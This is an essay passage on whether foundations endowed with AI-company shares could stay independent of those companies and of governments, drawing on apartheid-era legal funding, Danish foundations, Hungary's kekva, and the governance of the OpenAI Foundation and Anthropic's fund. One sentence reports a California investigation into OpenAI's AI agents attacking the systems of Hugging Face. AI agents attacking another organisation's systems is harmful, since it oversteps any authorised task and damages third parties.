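In 1979 Arthur Chaskalson and a few other South African lawyers opened the Legal Resources Centre in Johannesburg. The Ford Foundation, the Carnegie Corporation and the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, all American, paid for it at the start. They also supported the Centre for Applied Legal Studies, a research group at a local university.

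South African courts could not strike down an Act of Parliament, however unjust, so the lawyers looked for places where officials had exceeded the law. In the Komani case of 1980, the country's highest court threw out rules that officials had used to stop a worker's wife from living with him in Cape Town. In the Rikhoto case of 1983, it confirmed that Black workers who had spent ten years with one employer could stay in the city permanently, even if they had been on yearly contracts. Parliament then made it harder for such workers to bring their families. In 1986 the government abolished the pass laws, which had controlled where Black people could live and work.

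The South African government could harass these lawyers, but it could not tax or seize an endowment in New York. A 1974 law did let it cut off foreign money to political organisations, and it used that law against a national students' union and later against the United Democratic Front, the largest anti-apartheid coalition inside the country. The Legal Resources Centre kept its funding, perhaps because it worked through the courts and stayed out of party politics.

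Foundations paid for only part of the legal fight against apartheid. The International Defence and Aid Fund, which the South African government banned in 1966, secretly sent about £100 million into the country to pay political prisoners' lawyers and support their families. Much of the money came from governments, including Sweden's. Court cases did much less to end apartheid than strikes, uprisings and international sanctions.

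Around 1930, Carnegie had paid for a large study of poverty among white South Africans. The study recommended protecting white workers from Black competition, and historians often count it among the influences on apartheid. The same endowment later helped pay for lawyers to fight apartheid, which it could do only because it had survived its earlier mistake.

### What permanence added

A long life was neither necessary nor sufficient for an endowed institution to check power. The Garland Fund influenced American law for decades without being permanent. The monasteries and the waqfs were meant to last forever, but they did little to restrain their rulers.

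South Africa offers the best evidence that a foundation's long life can help it check power. Carnegie had existed for 68 years when the Legal Resources Centre opened, Ford for 43 and the Rockefeller Brothers Fund for 39. All three funded the Centre, and none could have done so if it had been bound to close after thirty years. Apartheid became official policy only in 1948, so none of the founders could have planned for these grants. New donors might have paid instead, as the Swedish government did for other work, but the Centre's lawyers did not have to wait for one to appear.

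Freedom to change course was at least as important as age. A waqf caretaker had to follow a dead founder's deed, while Ford's trustees could decide to fund civil-rights lawyers. Henry Ford's grandson resigned from the board in 1976, complaining that the foundation lived off capitalism but did little to support it. This will worry founders, because the same freedom allows mission drift, an institution's gradual departure from its original purpose. But a founder who rules out drift may leave an institution that cannot respond to anything new.

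Foundations with permanent endowments have also usually been cautious. According to HistPhil's *Radical Fund Book Forum* (2026), the large mainstream foundations have tended to prefer gradual change and expert advice to mass organising. The Garland Fund's directors did not need to preserve an institution for the next century, which probably made it easier for them to back groups that richer foundations avoided.

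Foundations most need to be independent of the particular body they want to oppose. American endowments could pay for lawsuits against the South African government because their money was in another country. German foundations held their assets in the state's own bonds, and state officials often managed them too. An endowment of shares in an AI company would be similarly exposed to that company.

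Governments have also taken endowments that posed no threat to them. Mehmed II, Henry VIII and the German government all needed money, two of them mainly for war. Only the 1969 Act was largely a response to foundations' conduct, and it left them with nearly all of their wealth. A foundation meant to outlast the AI transition may therefore be in more danger from a government that badly needs money than from politicians angry at the foundation. If automation reduced wage-tax revenue while many more people needed support, a very large endowment would be an obvious source of money.

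### How many endowments survive?

Famous old endowments make endowments look safer than they are. Merton College, Oxford, has had one since 1264. A legal scholar whom Kuran quotes thought its original rules could have passed as a waqf deed if written in Arabic. More than 800 English and Welsh religious houses also had endowments, and Henry VIII closed every one of them. In 1545 Parliament gave him the power to take the colleges as well, but he chose not to use it against those at Oxford and Cambridge.

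Many endowments also disappear without being confiscated. Kuran notes that waqfs often ran out of money because of unexpected repairs or bad management. Of the 1,902 caretakers who left their posts in the town of Sivas between 1700 and 1850, 74% died in office. Courts very rarely removed caretakers for incompetence, so a bad one had plenty of time to do damage.

Nobody seems to have produced good data on how long foundations that mainly give grants survive. The most useful figures come from Denmark, where foundations own many of the largest companies, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School and his colleagues found that a company owned by a foundation had about a 60% chance of surviving forty years, compared with about 10% for other companies. If the risk stayed constant, about 1.3% of the foundation-owned companies would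 disappear each year, compared with 5.6% of the others.

These numbers are for companies, and a foundation can outlive its company or lose control of it. Founders also tend to give foundations businesses that are already doing well, which would make foundation ownership look safer than it is. Denmark has had no hyperinflation or mass confiscation of foundations in the past century. Its company-owning foundations mostly look after their businesses and fund research and culture, so their survival is weak evidence about what happens to a foundation that regularly opposes its government.

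Even at the Danish rate, an endowment set up today would have only about a one in two chance of lasting until 2080. If political risk and dependence on one company's shares raised the yearly chance of losing it to 2%, that chance would fall to about one in three.

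## Could a foundation built on AI shares stay independent of AI companies and of governments?

The Ford Foundation initially owned little except shares in one car company, and it did not sell the last of them until 1974. The new AI endowments are in much the same position as the foundation was in the 1940s. Such a foundation can depend on the company in three ways. Its assets rise and fall with the company's share price, its directors may also run the company, and it may be waiting for further gifts that the donors can still withdraw. Even without these ties, it would still be subject to tax rules written by the government.

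### Assets that rise and fall with one company

Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $87.64 two trading days later. The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund lost about $20 billion on paper in that time, more than the Gates Foundation gives away in two years.

A fund can ignore a swing like that only until it starts making grants. During the dot-com boom, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation held mostly shares in Hewlett-Packard and its spin-off Agilent. Its assets fell from about $13 billion in 1999 to under $5 billion in 2002, and it laid off staff and cut its grants. But keeping the shares can also be very profitable. The Lilly Endowment kept a large stake in the drug maker Eli Lilly, and the company's success has made the endowment one of the biggest foundations in the country.

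A foundation meant to matter after the AI transition has less reason than most to gamble on keeping its AI shares, because nobody knows which AI company will be worth anything in 2060. If it sold them and invested across the whole stock market, it would still benefit if AI made companies in general richer.

### The OpenAI Foundation's board

Each American state has an attorney general who supervises charities on the public's behalf. OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, to accept its 2025 reorganisation. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the conditions Delaware secured. The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial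 general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' financial interests.

The foundation also has a safety and security committee that can stop the company from releasing a model, even one that meets the company's own risk limits. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend its meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

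A memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI requires the foundation to give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a weakening of its own right to appoint directors. The memorandum gives the attorney general no veto, but he could take a dispute to court in San Francisco.

These are considerable powers, but most of the foundation directors who hold them also sit on the company's board, so when they appoint that board they are mostly appointing themselves. The terms required only two foundation directors, Kolter and one other, to stay off the company's board, and gave OpenAI a year to appoint the second. It chose Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, in September 2026. The other nine of the foundation's eleven directors still sit on both boards, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical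 review of the first year under the agreement. Two of the nine, the bank executives David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined in July.

If the safety committee stopped a release and the company's value fell by 10%, the foundation would lose about $17 billion, or seventeen times the grants it has approved this year. Even directors who were not greedy might hesitate, because they might believe that $17 billion of medical research would do more good than the delay. The rule about considering only the mission may not help much, because a director could easily count the foundation's grants among the benefits to humanity.

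Directors who serve on both boards must take yearly training on the duties they owe to each. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide it. Some directors have other business interests. *OpenAI Report Card* reports that three OpenAI leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo, owned shares in the chip maker Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it, about two months after the agreement. Bret Taylor, the chair, also runs Sierra, a software company that partners with OpenAI. These interests are a good reason to want more outsiders on the foundation's board, though they don't prove that anyone acted badly.

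The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) collects objections from other charities. Orson Aguilar, a leader of the coalition Eyes on OpenAI, asked whether the OpenAI Foundation was a true foundation or "a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". The coalition wants the foundation to diversify its investments in case AI share prices collapse. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation compares OpenAI unfavourably with Californian health insurers that became for-profit companies in the 1990s, which had to leave their charitable wealth to new foundations with separate boards. When Blue Cross of California converted, one of these foundations took its shares in the new company, gradually sold them, and passed 80% of the proceeds to another, the California Endowment.

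OpenAI argues that the close tie helps the public. In announcing the reorganisation, Taylor said that the foundation's stake grows as the company succeeds, which gives it more to spend, and that the foundation's control keeps the business to its mission. Shared directors also know what the company is doing, which the foundation needs to supervise it properly. That is a fair argument for some overlap, but Kolter already gets the same information without a seat on the company's board, so the foundation does not need nine shared directors to stay informed.

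### Who controls Anthropic's fund and the founders' pledges

Anthropic's board still decides what the Public Benefit Fund does. The fund does not have to sell its shares, and Anthropic has set no limits on its spending beyond the ban on lobbying and political giving. The company has not announced when the fund will pay anything out, but it has promised to publish more about the fund's governance in the coming months.

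Anthropic may have to disclose less about this fund than a charitable foundation would. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) cites an Associated Press report that limited liability companies face weaker disclosure rules. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor, told the AP that payments outside conventional charity could make the public benefit harder to judge. The fund may do a great deal of good, but it cannot act as a counterweight to Anthropic while it remains a subsidiary.

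The founders' pledges to give away 80% of their shares are less certain than the fund. Anthropic's S-1 calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled when they will give or to whom. They must wait up to a year from the offering before selling most of their shares. The wording is ordinary legal caution and doesn't suggest that the founders plan to back out, but the uncertainty would affect any foundation counting on the money.

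Suppose a founder gives a new foundation $1 billion and promises another $9 billion over the next decade, and the trustees are considering whether to fund a lawsuit against Anthropic. If they thought the suit had a one in five chance of making the founder give the remaining money elsewhere, its expected cost would be $1.8 billion, far more than the legal fees. That could deter them even if the founder never mentioned the suit. Donors do change such plans. Warren Buffett gave the Gates Foundation Berkshire Hathaway shares every year from 2006, but announced in 2024 that it would receive nothing more after his death.

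A founder could remove this pressure by giving the whole sum at once, or by signing a pledge that the foundation could enforce in court. Raising money from many people would also help. About half of Anthropic's 5,300 employees take part in its matching scheme, according to Pollard and Canelakes. The technology news site TechCrunch estimates that they have pledged about $23 billion, or nearly $9 million each on average. A foundation with a hundred such donors could offend any one of them and carry on. It might still hesitate to offend them all, since they work for the same company and own the same shares.

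### Selling the shares or keeping control

A foundation that sold its shares in an AI company would become financially independent of the company, but it could also lose its say in what the company does. If the foundation can stop the release of a dangerous model, that power might do the public more good than all its grants.

Control is worth keeping only if the foundation could use it in a crisis. OpenAI's nonprofit board had full legal control of the business in November 2023, when it fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being candid with it. Employees revolted, and the board could not make them stay. Investors also applied pressure, and Altman was back within four days. Most of the directors who had fired him then left (Stokel-Walker 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

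The Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark has had more success. It controls the drug maker Novo Nordisk through shares with extra votes. In the autumn of 2025 the two boards disagreed about how quickly to replace the company's directors, and most of those directors left. The foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, then became the company's chair too. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy, critics of OpenAI often cite this foundation as the better model because its board is independent, but the two boards now have the same chair. The dispute was about reviving a struggling business, so it shows that a foundation can impose its will on a company, but not that it would do so to protect the public at the expense of profits.

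A minority stake gives much less power. In 2002 the Packard Foundation owned about 10% of Hewlett-Packard and opposed its merger with Compaq, as did the founders' families, but shareholders narrowly approved it. A foundation in this position gives up little influence by selling its shares.

A foundation can sell shares in an AI company without giving up control if control comes from a separate class of shares. Under the California memorandum, the OpenAI Foundation keeps control for as long as it holds its Class N shares, and the memorandum sets no minimum for its ordinary holdings. It could apparently sell most of its ordinary shares and still appoint the company's directors. With its present stake of about 26%, the foundation loses $260 million for every $1 billion fall in the company's value. With a 2% stake, it would lose $20 million, so deciding to stop a release would be much easier.

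Anthropic has already separated voting power from financial value. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, can elect a majority of the board through shares that pay nothing. The Public Benefit Fund holds valuable shares that carry no vote. According to Anthropic, these would generally convert to ordinary voting shares if the fund transferred them to an unaffiliated charity. But the founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so a charity with a 5% stake would have about 2.5% of the votes. Any charity that received Anthropic shares would therefore lose almost no power by selling them.

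The founders can give away nearly everything and keep their influence. Each needs to hold only 2% of the ordinary shares they owned at the offering to help decide how to vote the special share, according to Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*. They would therefore keep the power that a counterweight is meant to check, though they would have less to gain from using it badly.

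### The limit on business holdings

Under a 1969 US law, many private foundations could not keep more than 20% of an AI company's voting shares. The limit also counts shares held by insiders, such as major donors and their close relatives, and it rises to 35% if unrelated people effectively control the company. When insiders alone are over the limit, the foundation may keep only about 2% of the company. It normally has five years to dispose of shares it received as a gift, and the tax authorities can allow five more for very large gifts. After that, it owes a yearly tax of 10% of the value of the excess, then 200% if it still does not sell. Donor-advised funds face a similar limit.

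The rule doesn't apply to the OpenAI Foundation, because it is a public charity. If it became a private foundation, as Berger suspects it eventually will, its power to appoint the whole company board would put it far over the limit. It would have to give up control unless it could persuade the tax authorities that running OpenAI was charitable work. In 2018 Congress created an exception for foundations that own all of a company's voting shares and receive all of its profits, to help Newman's Own, a food company that gives its profits to charity. A foundation cannot use the exception if its company has outside investors.

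The founders of Anthropic would have a similar problem if they put their pledged shares, about 7.5% of the company, into one private foundation. The law normally measures voting power by the ability to elect directors. The founders' special share carries a majority of the votes for only a minority of the seats, so lawyers could argue about whether the founders together exceed the limit. If the founders did exceed it, the foundation would have to sell or give away more than $80 billion of its $112 billion. That would be an advantage for a counterweight, because it would force even reluctant trustees to diversify.

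### Pressure from Washington since 2025

The government could still put pressure on a foundation with a broad portfolio and an independent board, for example by raising its taxes. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to raise the tax on private foundations' investment income from 1.39% to as much as 10% for those with at least $5 billion in assets. The Senate dropped the increase, but Congress raised the tax on the richest universities' investment income from 1.4% to as much as 8%.

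Foundations could have survived the House's top tax rate of 10%. A $20 billion foundation earning 5% a year would have paid $100 million a year instead of about $14 million, and after fifty years its endowment would have been about a fifth smaller. The higher rate would have cost foundations funded with new AI shares more, because the tax covers the gain on any shares a foundation sells, measured from the price the donor paid. Anthropic's founders paid almost nothing for theirs. If a private foundation sold all $112 billion of their pledged shares, it would owe about $1.6 billion at the present rate and about $11 billion at 10%. A higher tax would therefore discourage foundations from selling their shares and becoming financially independent of the AI companies.

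Threats and investigations probably worried foundations more than the tax did. In January 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to list targets for investigations of diversity programmes, which could include foundations with at least $500 million in assets. That spring he threatened to end Harvard's tax exemption. According to the New York Times, a senior Justice Department official told several prosecutors' offices in August to draft plans for investigating Open Society Foundations, the network founded by the investor George Soros. Open Society denied wrongdoing and called the accusations politically motivated.

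In September, after the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, Vice-President JD Vance criticised the tax treatment of Open Society and the Ford Foundation. Trump then signed a memorandum telling investigators to pursue the funders of political violence and the tax authorities to ensure that no tax-exempt organisation was paying for it. Funding violence was already a crime, so foundations mainly feared that officials would stretch the definition of violence to cover ordinary protest.

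Some foundations resisted openly, and in April 2025 hundreds signed a joint statement defending their freedom to choose what to fund. The MacArthur Foundation raised its payout rate to at least 6% for two years, and the Freedom Together Foundation, which supports democracy and labour groups, doubled its rate to 10%. Others became more cautious. The Gates Foundation stopped working with Arabella Advisors, a consulting firm that conservatives had attacked for managing left-leaning funds, although it described this as a business decision.

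The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropy of Meta founder Mark Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, closed its diversity team and wound down its grants for social advocacy, citing the changing legal and regulatory climate. Its money comes mostly from Meta shares, and Zuckerberg runs Meta, which had a great deal of business before the government. He may have changed his mind about these causes, but a founder whose company needs regulators' goodwill has a reason for caution that MacArthur's trustees do not.

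A foundation that held mostly AI shares would be exposed in the same way. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents and safeguards. California was already investigating an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. These investigations may be justified, but if government action cut Anthropic's share price by a fifth, its fund would lose about $15 billion even if no official acted against the fund directly. A hostile government could cause such a loss on purpose, and the foundation would struggle to prove the intent.

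State officials can have mixed motives too. The California memorandum protects the foundation's control of OpenAI, but it also praises the company's jobs and tax revenue and requires notice before OpenAI moves its headquarters out of the state. In 2002 the charitable trust that controls the Hershey chocolate company tried to sell it, partly to spread its investments. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, went to court to stop the sale, and the trust gave up. A future attorney general who wanted to keep OpenAI in California might object if the foundation tried to sell control of the company.

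### Protections that depend on the courts

The Constitution protects foundations better than any ordinary law because Congress cannot repeal it by itself. It bars officials from punishing an organisation for its views, and in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that a regulator cannot get around this by pressing banks and insurers to drop an organisation it dislikes. It also bars the government from confiscating a foundation's property without compensation. But neither rule prevents a tax on every large foundation, and Congress could set that tax much higher than 10%.

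Ordinary statutes cover some of the remaining risks. It is a crime for the president, the vice-president or most cabinet members to ask the tax authorities to audit a particular taxpayer. The tax authorities must also investigate before revoking a charity's tax exemption, and the charity can then challenge the decision in court. But enforcing the audit law against a president or cabinet member would depend on the Justice Department, and the president can dismiss the attorney general who runs it. Congress could also repeal these statutes.

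All of these protections require judges who will rule against the government and officials who will obey those rulings. American courts were still ruling against the government in September 2025, when a federal judge found that the administration had illegally cut off more than $2 billion of Harvard's research funding in retaliation for its speech.

Courts can also be too slow. In 2006 the US Treasury froze the assets of KindHearts, an Ohio charity that sent aid to Palestinians and others, while it investigated possible links to Hamas. Three years later a judge ruled that the freeze had violated the charity's constitutional rights. KindHearts never reopened, and after a settlement in 2011 it gave away its remaining money and dissolved.

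Assets and staff in another country offer some protection even if the courts fail. Open Society moved its main European office from Budapest to Berlin in 2018, when Hungary's government was passing laws against groups with foreign funding. The European Union's top court ruled against one of those laws two years later, but Open Society could move without waiting for the ruling because its endowment was outside Hungary. An American foundation would find it much harder to leave the United States, since state attorneys general supervise its assets and federal law can impose a heavy tax when it gives up its foundation status. Donors of AI shares could set up a separate foundation abroad from the start, but they would usually lose the income-tax deduction and have to choose a country whose courts they expected to trust for decades.

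### A test of independence

Four checks cover most of these risks and work for any foundation whose accounts and board membership are public. The one-tenth threshold for assets is a rule of thumb.

| What to check | A good sign | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | No company makes up more than about a tenth | Nearly everything is in OpenAI | Everything is in Anthropic |
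| Appointments | Neither the donors nor the company choose most trustees | Nine of eleven directors also sit on the company's board | Anthropic's board is in charge |
| Legal seat | Independent courts, with some money in a second country | United States only | Part of an American company |
| Critics of its donors | It has funded work that could cost its donors money | One grant to a member of a critical coalition | No recipients announced |

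The grant in the last row went to PICO California, a network of community and religious groups that belongs to the Eyes on OpenAI coalition. The OpenAI Foundation gave it $450,000 in general support, with no limits on advocacy beyond the usual rules for charities. The network's director said it would stay in the coalition and keep pressing the foundation to give more.

This counts in the foundation's favour. But OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofit critics, including the San Francisco Foundation, during its court battle with Elon Musk, who was suing it for $134 billion. It demanded internal messages about their organising and funding. OpenAI was looking for ties to Musk, while the critics saw the subpoenas as intimidation. PICO's grant is also small enough for OpenAI to ignore. Better evidence of independence would be a large, multi-year grant to a group suing OpenAI or campaigning for a law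 that would reduce its profits.

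## Would such foundations check concentrated power or be another form of it?

A foundation that no company or government could control would be very hard for anyone to correct. Americans worried about this before most of their big foundations existed. When John D. Rockefeller asked Congress to charter one in 1910, politicians feared it would undermine democracy, as McKey (2025) recounts in *A New Age of Trillionaire Philanthropy Is Coming. Democracies Should Be Wary*. Rockefeller's advisers offered to cap the endowment at $100 million and to let a group of public officials and university presidents veto new trustees. The bill still failed, and Rockefeller got a charter from New York State with neither condition.

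### The democratic objection

Rob Reich developed the modern version of this complaint in *Just Giving* (2018). A large foundation turns private assets into public influence, and Reich thinks this power deserves scrutiny more than gratitude. A shop that sells bad goods loses customers, and a politician with bad policies may lose an election, but a foundation can fund a bad idea for thirty years without suffering any consequences. Its grantees are the people most likely to notice the mistake, but they have a reason not to point it out because they want another grant. McKey quotes Reich's description of foundations as "perhaps the most unaccountable, nontransparent, peculiar institutional form" in a democratic society.

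The public also helps pay for these foundations. American donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, and they owe no capital gains tax on shares they give away. In the Asterisk discussion, Berger said the subsidy for a donor in the top tax bracket can approach two dollars for every dollar of the donor's own. A gift of $3 billion might therefore cost the donor little more than $1 billion. Many small donors get little or no subsidy. The AI founders may get a somewhat smaller subsidy than Berger described, because the law limits how much of a year's income a donor can deduct, and someone who gives away most of a fortune soon reaches the limit.

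In *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022), the political theorist Emma Saunders-Hastings argues that unequal influence is only part of the problem. Donors can also treat people as inferiors by deciding what is good for them, even if the donors are right. In 2010, for example, Mark Zuckerberg gave $100 million to reform the schools of Newark, New Jersey, and many residents first heard about it when he announced the gift on Oprah Winfrey's television show. Four years later they elected a mayor who opposed the reforms, but the state ran the schools and could ignore him. Harvard researchers later found that pupils' progress improved in English but not in maths. By Saunders-Hastings's reasoning, better results in both subjects would not have answered the residents' complaint.

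The objection would probably be stronger after the AI transition. Congress could restrict foundations in 1969 because it still answered to voters. Ordinary people who had lost so much influence that they needed a foundation to fight for them would also have lost the means to correct it. The new endowments might also be much larger by then. If AI shares became ten times as valuable relative to everything else, the endowments would grow from about 0.2% of American household wealth to about 2%, and a few boards would control most of that money.

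The blogger John McIntire, writing about the AI donors in 2026, calls the good billionaire "a politician without voters" and accuses such donors of starving the bodies that should act as countervailing powers. He would tax the AI fortunes and use the money for large grants to established institutions such as the World Health Organization. This would give elected governments more say over the money, but it would give no one new money to oppose them.

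### Rule by dead donors

A perpetual foundation may also be carrying out the wishes of someone who died centuries ago. The economist Anne-Robert-Jacques Turgot, later France's finance minister, attacked such foundations in a 1757 article for the *Encyclopédie*. He thought founders acted largely from vanity and could not know what later generations would need. Even a good purpose would fail in time, he argued, because a founder cannot pass on his enthusiasm to later administrators. He also warned that endowments accumulate. If everyone who had ever lived had kept a tomb, he wrote, the living would have to knock the tombs down to find land for crops. He concluded that governments could redirect or abolish old foundations for the public good. In 1789 the French revolutionaries took over the Church's property.

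John Stuart Mill, the English philosopher, agreed with much of this. In an 1833 essay on corporation and church property, he objected to making a founder's wish on one day a rule for centuries, when the founder might have abandoned it the next morning. He thought the state should respect a founder's instructions during the founder's life and for as long afterwards as a prudent person could foresee, which he did not think was very long. After that, the state should be free to find a better use for the money.

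But Mill also defended endowments, most fully in an essay of 1869. Governments mostly pay for what the majority already believes in, and markets supply what customers already know they want. Endowments could support schools and ideas that were unpopular at the time but might prove right. Mill objected more to binding instructions than to independent money, so most of his criticism doesn't apply to a foundation whose living trustees can change its purposes. Reich's criticism still does, because trustees who are free to ignore the founder have even more power.

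AI could make the older problem worse. Turgot assumed that later administrators would lose interest in what the founder wanted. A founder might now leave detailed instructions to an AI system that would apply them faithfully for as long as the money lasted.

### Reich's defence and its limits

Reich thinks foundations can still earn a place in a democracy, and *Just Giving* offers two main reasons. One is that many foundations with different interests can fill some of the gaps in government funding. Governments tend to fund what most voters want, which leaves out some minority needs and tastes, such as treatments for rare diseases or experimental art. Reich puts limited weight on this argument, because rich people choose which gaps to fill based on their own interests.

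Reich relies more on foundations' ability to wait. Politicians want results before the next election and companies want profits within a few years, but a foundation can pay for an experiment that takes twenty. If the experiment succeeds, the foundation should present it to the public and let a legislature decide whether to adopt it. In the Asterisk discussion, he described a donor who does this as a humble petitioner to government. He did not extend this defence to the very distant future, and called much of the planning for events 300 years away guesswork.

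Andrew Carnegie's public libraries come close to Reich's model. Carnegie paid for a building only if the town provided the land and promised to spend a tenth of the building's cost every year on running it. Towns could refuse, and some did. In 1904 the voters of Wheeling, West Virginia, turned down a library after local unions campaigned against it, partly because Carnegie's company had crushed a steelworkers' strike at Homestead twelve years earlier.

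This defence suits libraries better than it suits a counterweight, which cannot wait for the approval of the government it opposes. Reich also thinks that philanthropists become more dangerous to democracy the more they try to change public policy, and a counterweight would spend much of its time doing that. Lawsuits partly avoid these problems. When a foundation pays for a case against a ministry, it still has to ask someone else to decide, and that person is a judge independent of the foundation. Lawsuits would not help if the government controlled the judges as well, but by then it could probably take the foundation's endowment.

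### Where Reich and Berger disagreed

Berger's defence begins with individuals. As a student, he became interested in philanthropy by asking what he owed to other people. He then helped people who gave hundreds or thousands of dollars a year choose effective charities. He sees a billionaire's giving as broadly the same activity on a larger scale, with both kinds of donor pursuing their own idea of a good life and a good world. He told Reich that expecting donors to justify themselves to the public was "not liberal enough" and left too little room for individual freedom.

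Reich accepted that donors are expressing their moral convictions, but asked why this should entitle them to tax subsidies, legal protection for their wishes, and foundations that can last forever with so little accountability. He gave the example of Bill Gates, who saw a documentary about a social-studies course while exercising and decided to pilot the course in American schools. Reich said he also has ideas about education when he exercises, but doesn't have Gates's money.

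Berger and Reich were partly answering different questions. Berger was defending the freedom to give money away, while Reich was asking what legal privileges that giving should receive. Berger criticises some of those privileges too, and considers the tax advantages for rich donors a bigger problem than donor-advised funds. Both agree that philanthropy can do things that markets and elections neglect, though Berger would include not only experiments but any public good that governments and companies undersupply.

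Reich and Berger still disagree about whether a gift's size changes its nature. A school board can ignore a teacher who gives $500 to a campaign to change how local schools are run, but a founder who gives $500 million may be able to decide the matter. Reich has the better argument in cases like this, where a gift can take a decision away from the people who are supposed to make it. Berger's position is stronger when the recipients can refuse, as a family can when a charity offers it a mosquito net.

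A foundation that relies on Berger's defence doesn't need its opponents' approval, which suits a counterweight. But the defence protects all donors equally, including those who use a foundation to keep their own side in power.

### Hungary's public-interest foundations

Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party governed Hungary from 2010 to 2026. In 2019 it began moving state universities into new foundations, and in 2021 it added museums, farms, palaces and company shares. Hungarians call these foundations *kekva*, from the Hungarian initials for "public-interest asset-management foundations performing a public task". The law designated 32 of them, according to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Creating a parallel state structure I*. They received at least 3,000 billion forints (roughly €8 billion) of public wealth, according to a state audit cited by Rovó, Tóth-Szenesi and colleagues (2026) in *Ez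 az a törvény, ami miatt magzatpózban sírhatnak a fideszesek*. Kovats reports in *University governance reform in an illiberal democracy* that by 2022 three-quarters of public higher education institutions had moved to such foundations, and the share of students at public institutions had fallen from 86% to 21%.

On paper, Hungary's university foundations had the independence that the argument for lasting endowments requires. By law, they were to be independent of whatever government was in power, according to Átlátszó's *Hidden privatization* (2022). Trustees held their seats for life, and only they could choose new members. Changing the rules required a two-thirds majority in parliament. The minister László Palkovics said this was for "financial and legal stability", according to a report reposted by History News Network as *Hungary Transfers 11 Universities to Foundations Led by Orban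 Allies*. Orbán promised universities more independence from the government, but he also said that people with "internationalist and globalist" views should not sit on their boards, according to the press review BudaPost.

Fidesz politicians and their allies filled many of the seats. The finance minister ran Óbuda University's foundation, and Balázs Orbán, the prime minister's political director (no relation), chaired the board of the Mathias Corvinus Collegium (MCC), a network of colleges with its own think tank. The University of Debrecen's foundation received 470 properties and half of a company rebuilding a football stadium. MCC received €1.3 billion in shares of an oil company and a drug maker. That was more than the 2019 budget of all 27 public higher education institutions in Hungary, according to Verfassungsblog (2025), a forum on constitutional law.

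If Fidesz had narrowly lost the 2022 election, the new government would have controlled the ministries, but people chosen by Fidesz would still have run most of the universities through foundations. Those foundations would have been rich, permanent and beyond the government's control, and they would have protected a faction that voters had just rejected.

Fidesz won that election, and the first serious pressure came from abroad. In December 2022 the European Union froze about €6.3 billion in funding for Hungary over concerns about corruption and the rule of law. It also kept the foundations' universities out of its research programme because of their governance model, according to Times Higher Education's *EU moves to restore Horizon Europe access for Hungary* (2026). Ministers left the boards in early 2023, but the restrictions stayed.

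In April 2026 Fidesz lost to Péter Magyar's Tisza party, which won more than two-thirds of the seats, enough to overcome the two-thirds rule that would have stopped an ordinary majority. According to Bódog (2026), in *Az állam visszakéri a pénzt a kekváktól*, parliament amended the constitution on 15 June so that the state would get back everything it had given the foundations. Where the state had joined other founders, it would take back only its own contribution. The same amendment barred anyone who had been prime minister for eight years from serving again, which ruled out Orbán.

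Eight days later, parliament voted 142 to 39 for a package of laws to release the EU money (Pester Lloyd's *Parlament beschließt EU-Fonds-Gesetze und Medienreform*, 2026). The government then ordered 16 foundations that did not run universities, including MCC, to close on 31 July and appointed a commissioner to examine each one's accounts (F. Szabó's *Itt a vége, az MCC mellett két hét múlva felszámolják Áder, Schmidt*, 2026). By the end of August it had divided their assets among the ministries (Népszava's *Visszavette a Tisza-kormány a megszüntetett kekvák vagyonát, és szétosztotta a tárcák között*, 2026).

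In July the justice minister, Márta Görög, announced a bill that would require new boards and stricter rules on transparency and conflicts of interest at the remaining foundations (Népszava's *Görög Márta bejelentette, hogy a kekvákból csak az állami vagyon kerül vissza*, 2026). In October the EU released €4.2 billion and lifted the restrictions on Hungarian universities, which may be able to rejoin EU exchange and research programmes in spring 2027 (Xinhua's *Hungary regains access to 4.2 bln euros in EU funds*, 2026).

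Some of the features that made Hungary's foundations alarming are ordinary in the United States, where trustees of a private foundation can also serve for life, choose their own successors and decide on grants in secret. Hungary's foundations were different because their wealth had belonged to the public, one party had set up their boards, and those boards controlled most of the country's higher education. The AI endowments come from private fortunes, so apart from the tax subsidy, a government would have a much weaker claim to them.

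The way the Hungarian foundations ended also suggests that an endowed counterweight may not last. Within five months of an election, a government with a two-thirds majority had closed institutions run by its opponents and given their property to its own ministries. It had a good case, since the state had given most of that property away only a few years before. But Orbán had also held a two-thirds majority, and he could have used it against an endowment that funded his critics.

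Orbán did force out one such institution, the Central European University, which George Soros had founded and endowed. According to Verfassungsblog, a 2017 law on foreign universities led it to move its degree programmes from Budapest to Austria. Orbán's supporters saw the university as a political base for Soros, much as his opponents later saw MCC as one for Fidesz. A two-thirds rule protects both kinds of institution equally.

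### Telling a counterweight from an entrenched interest

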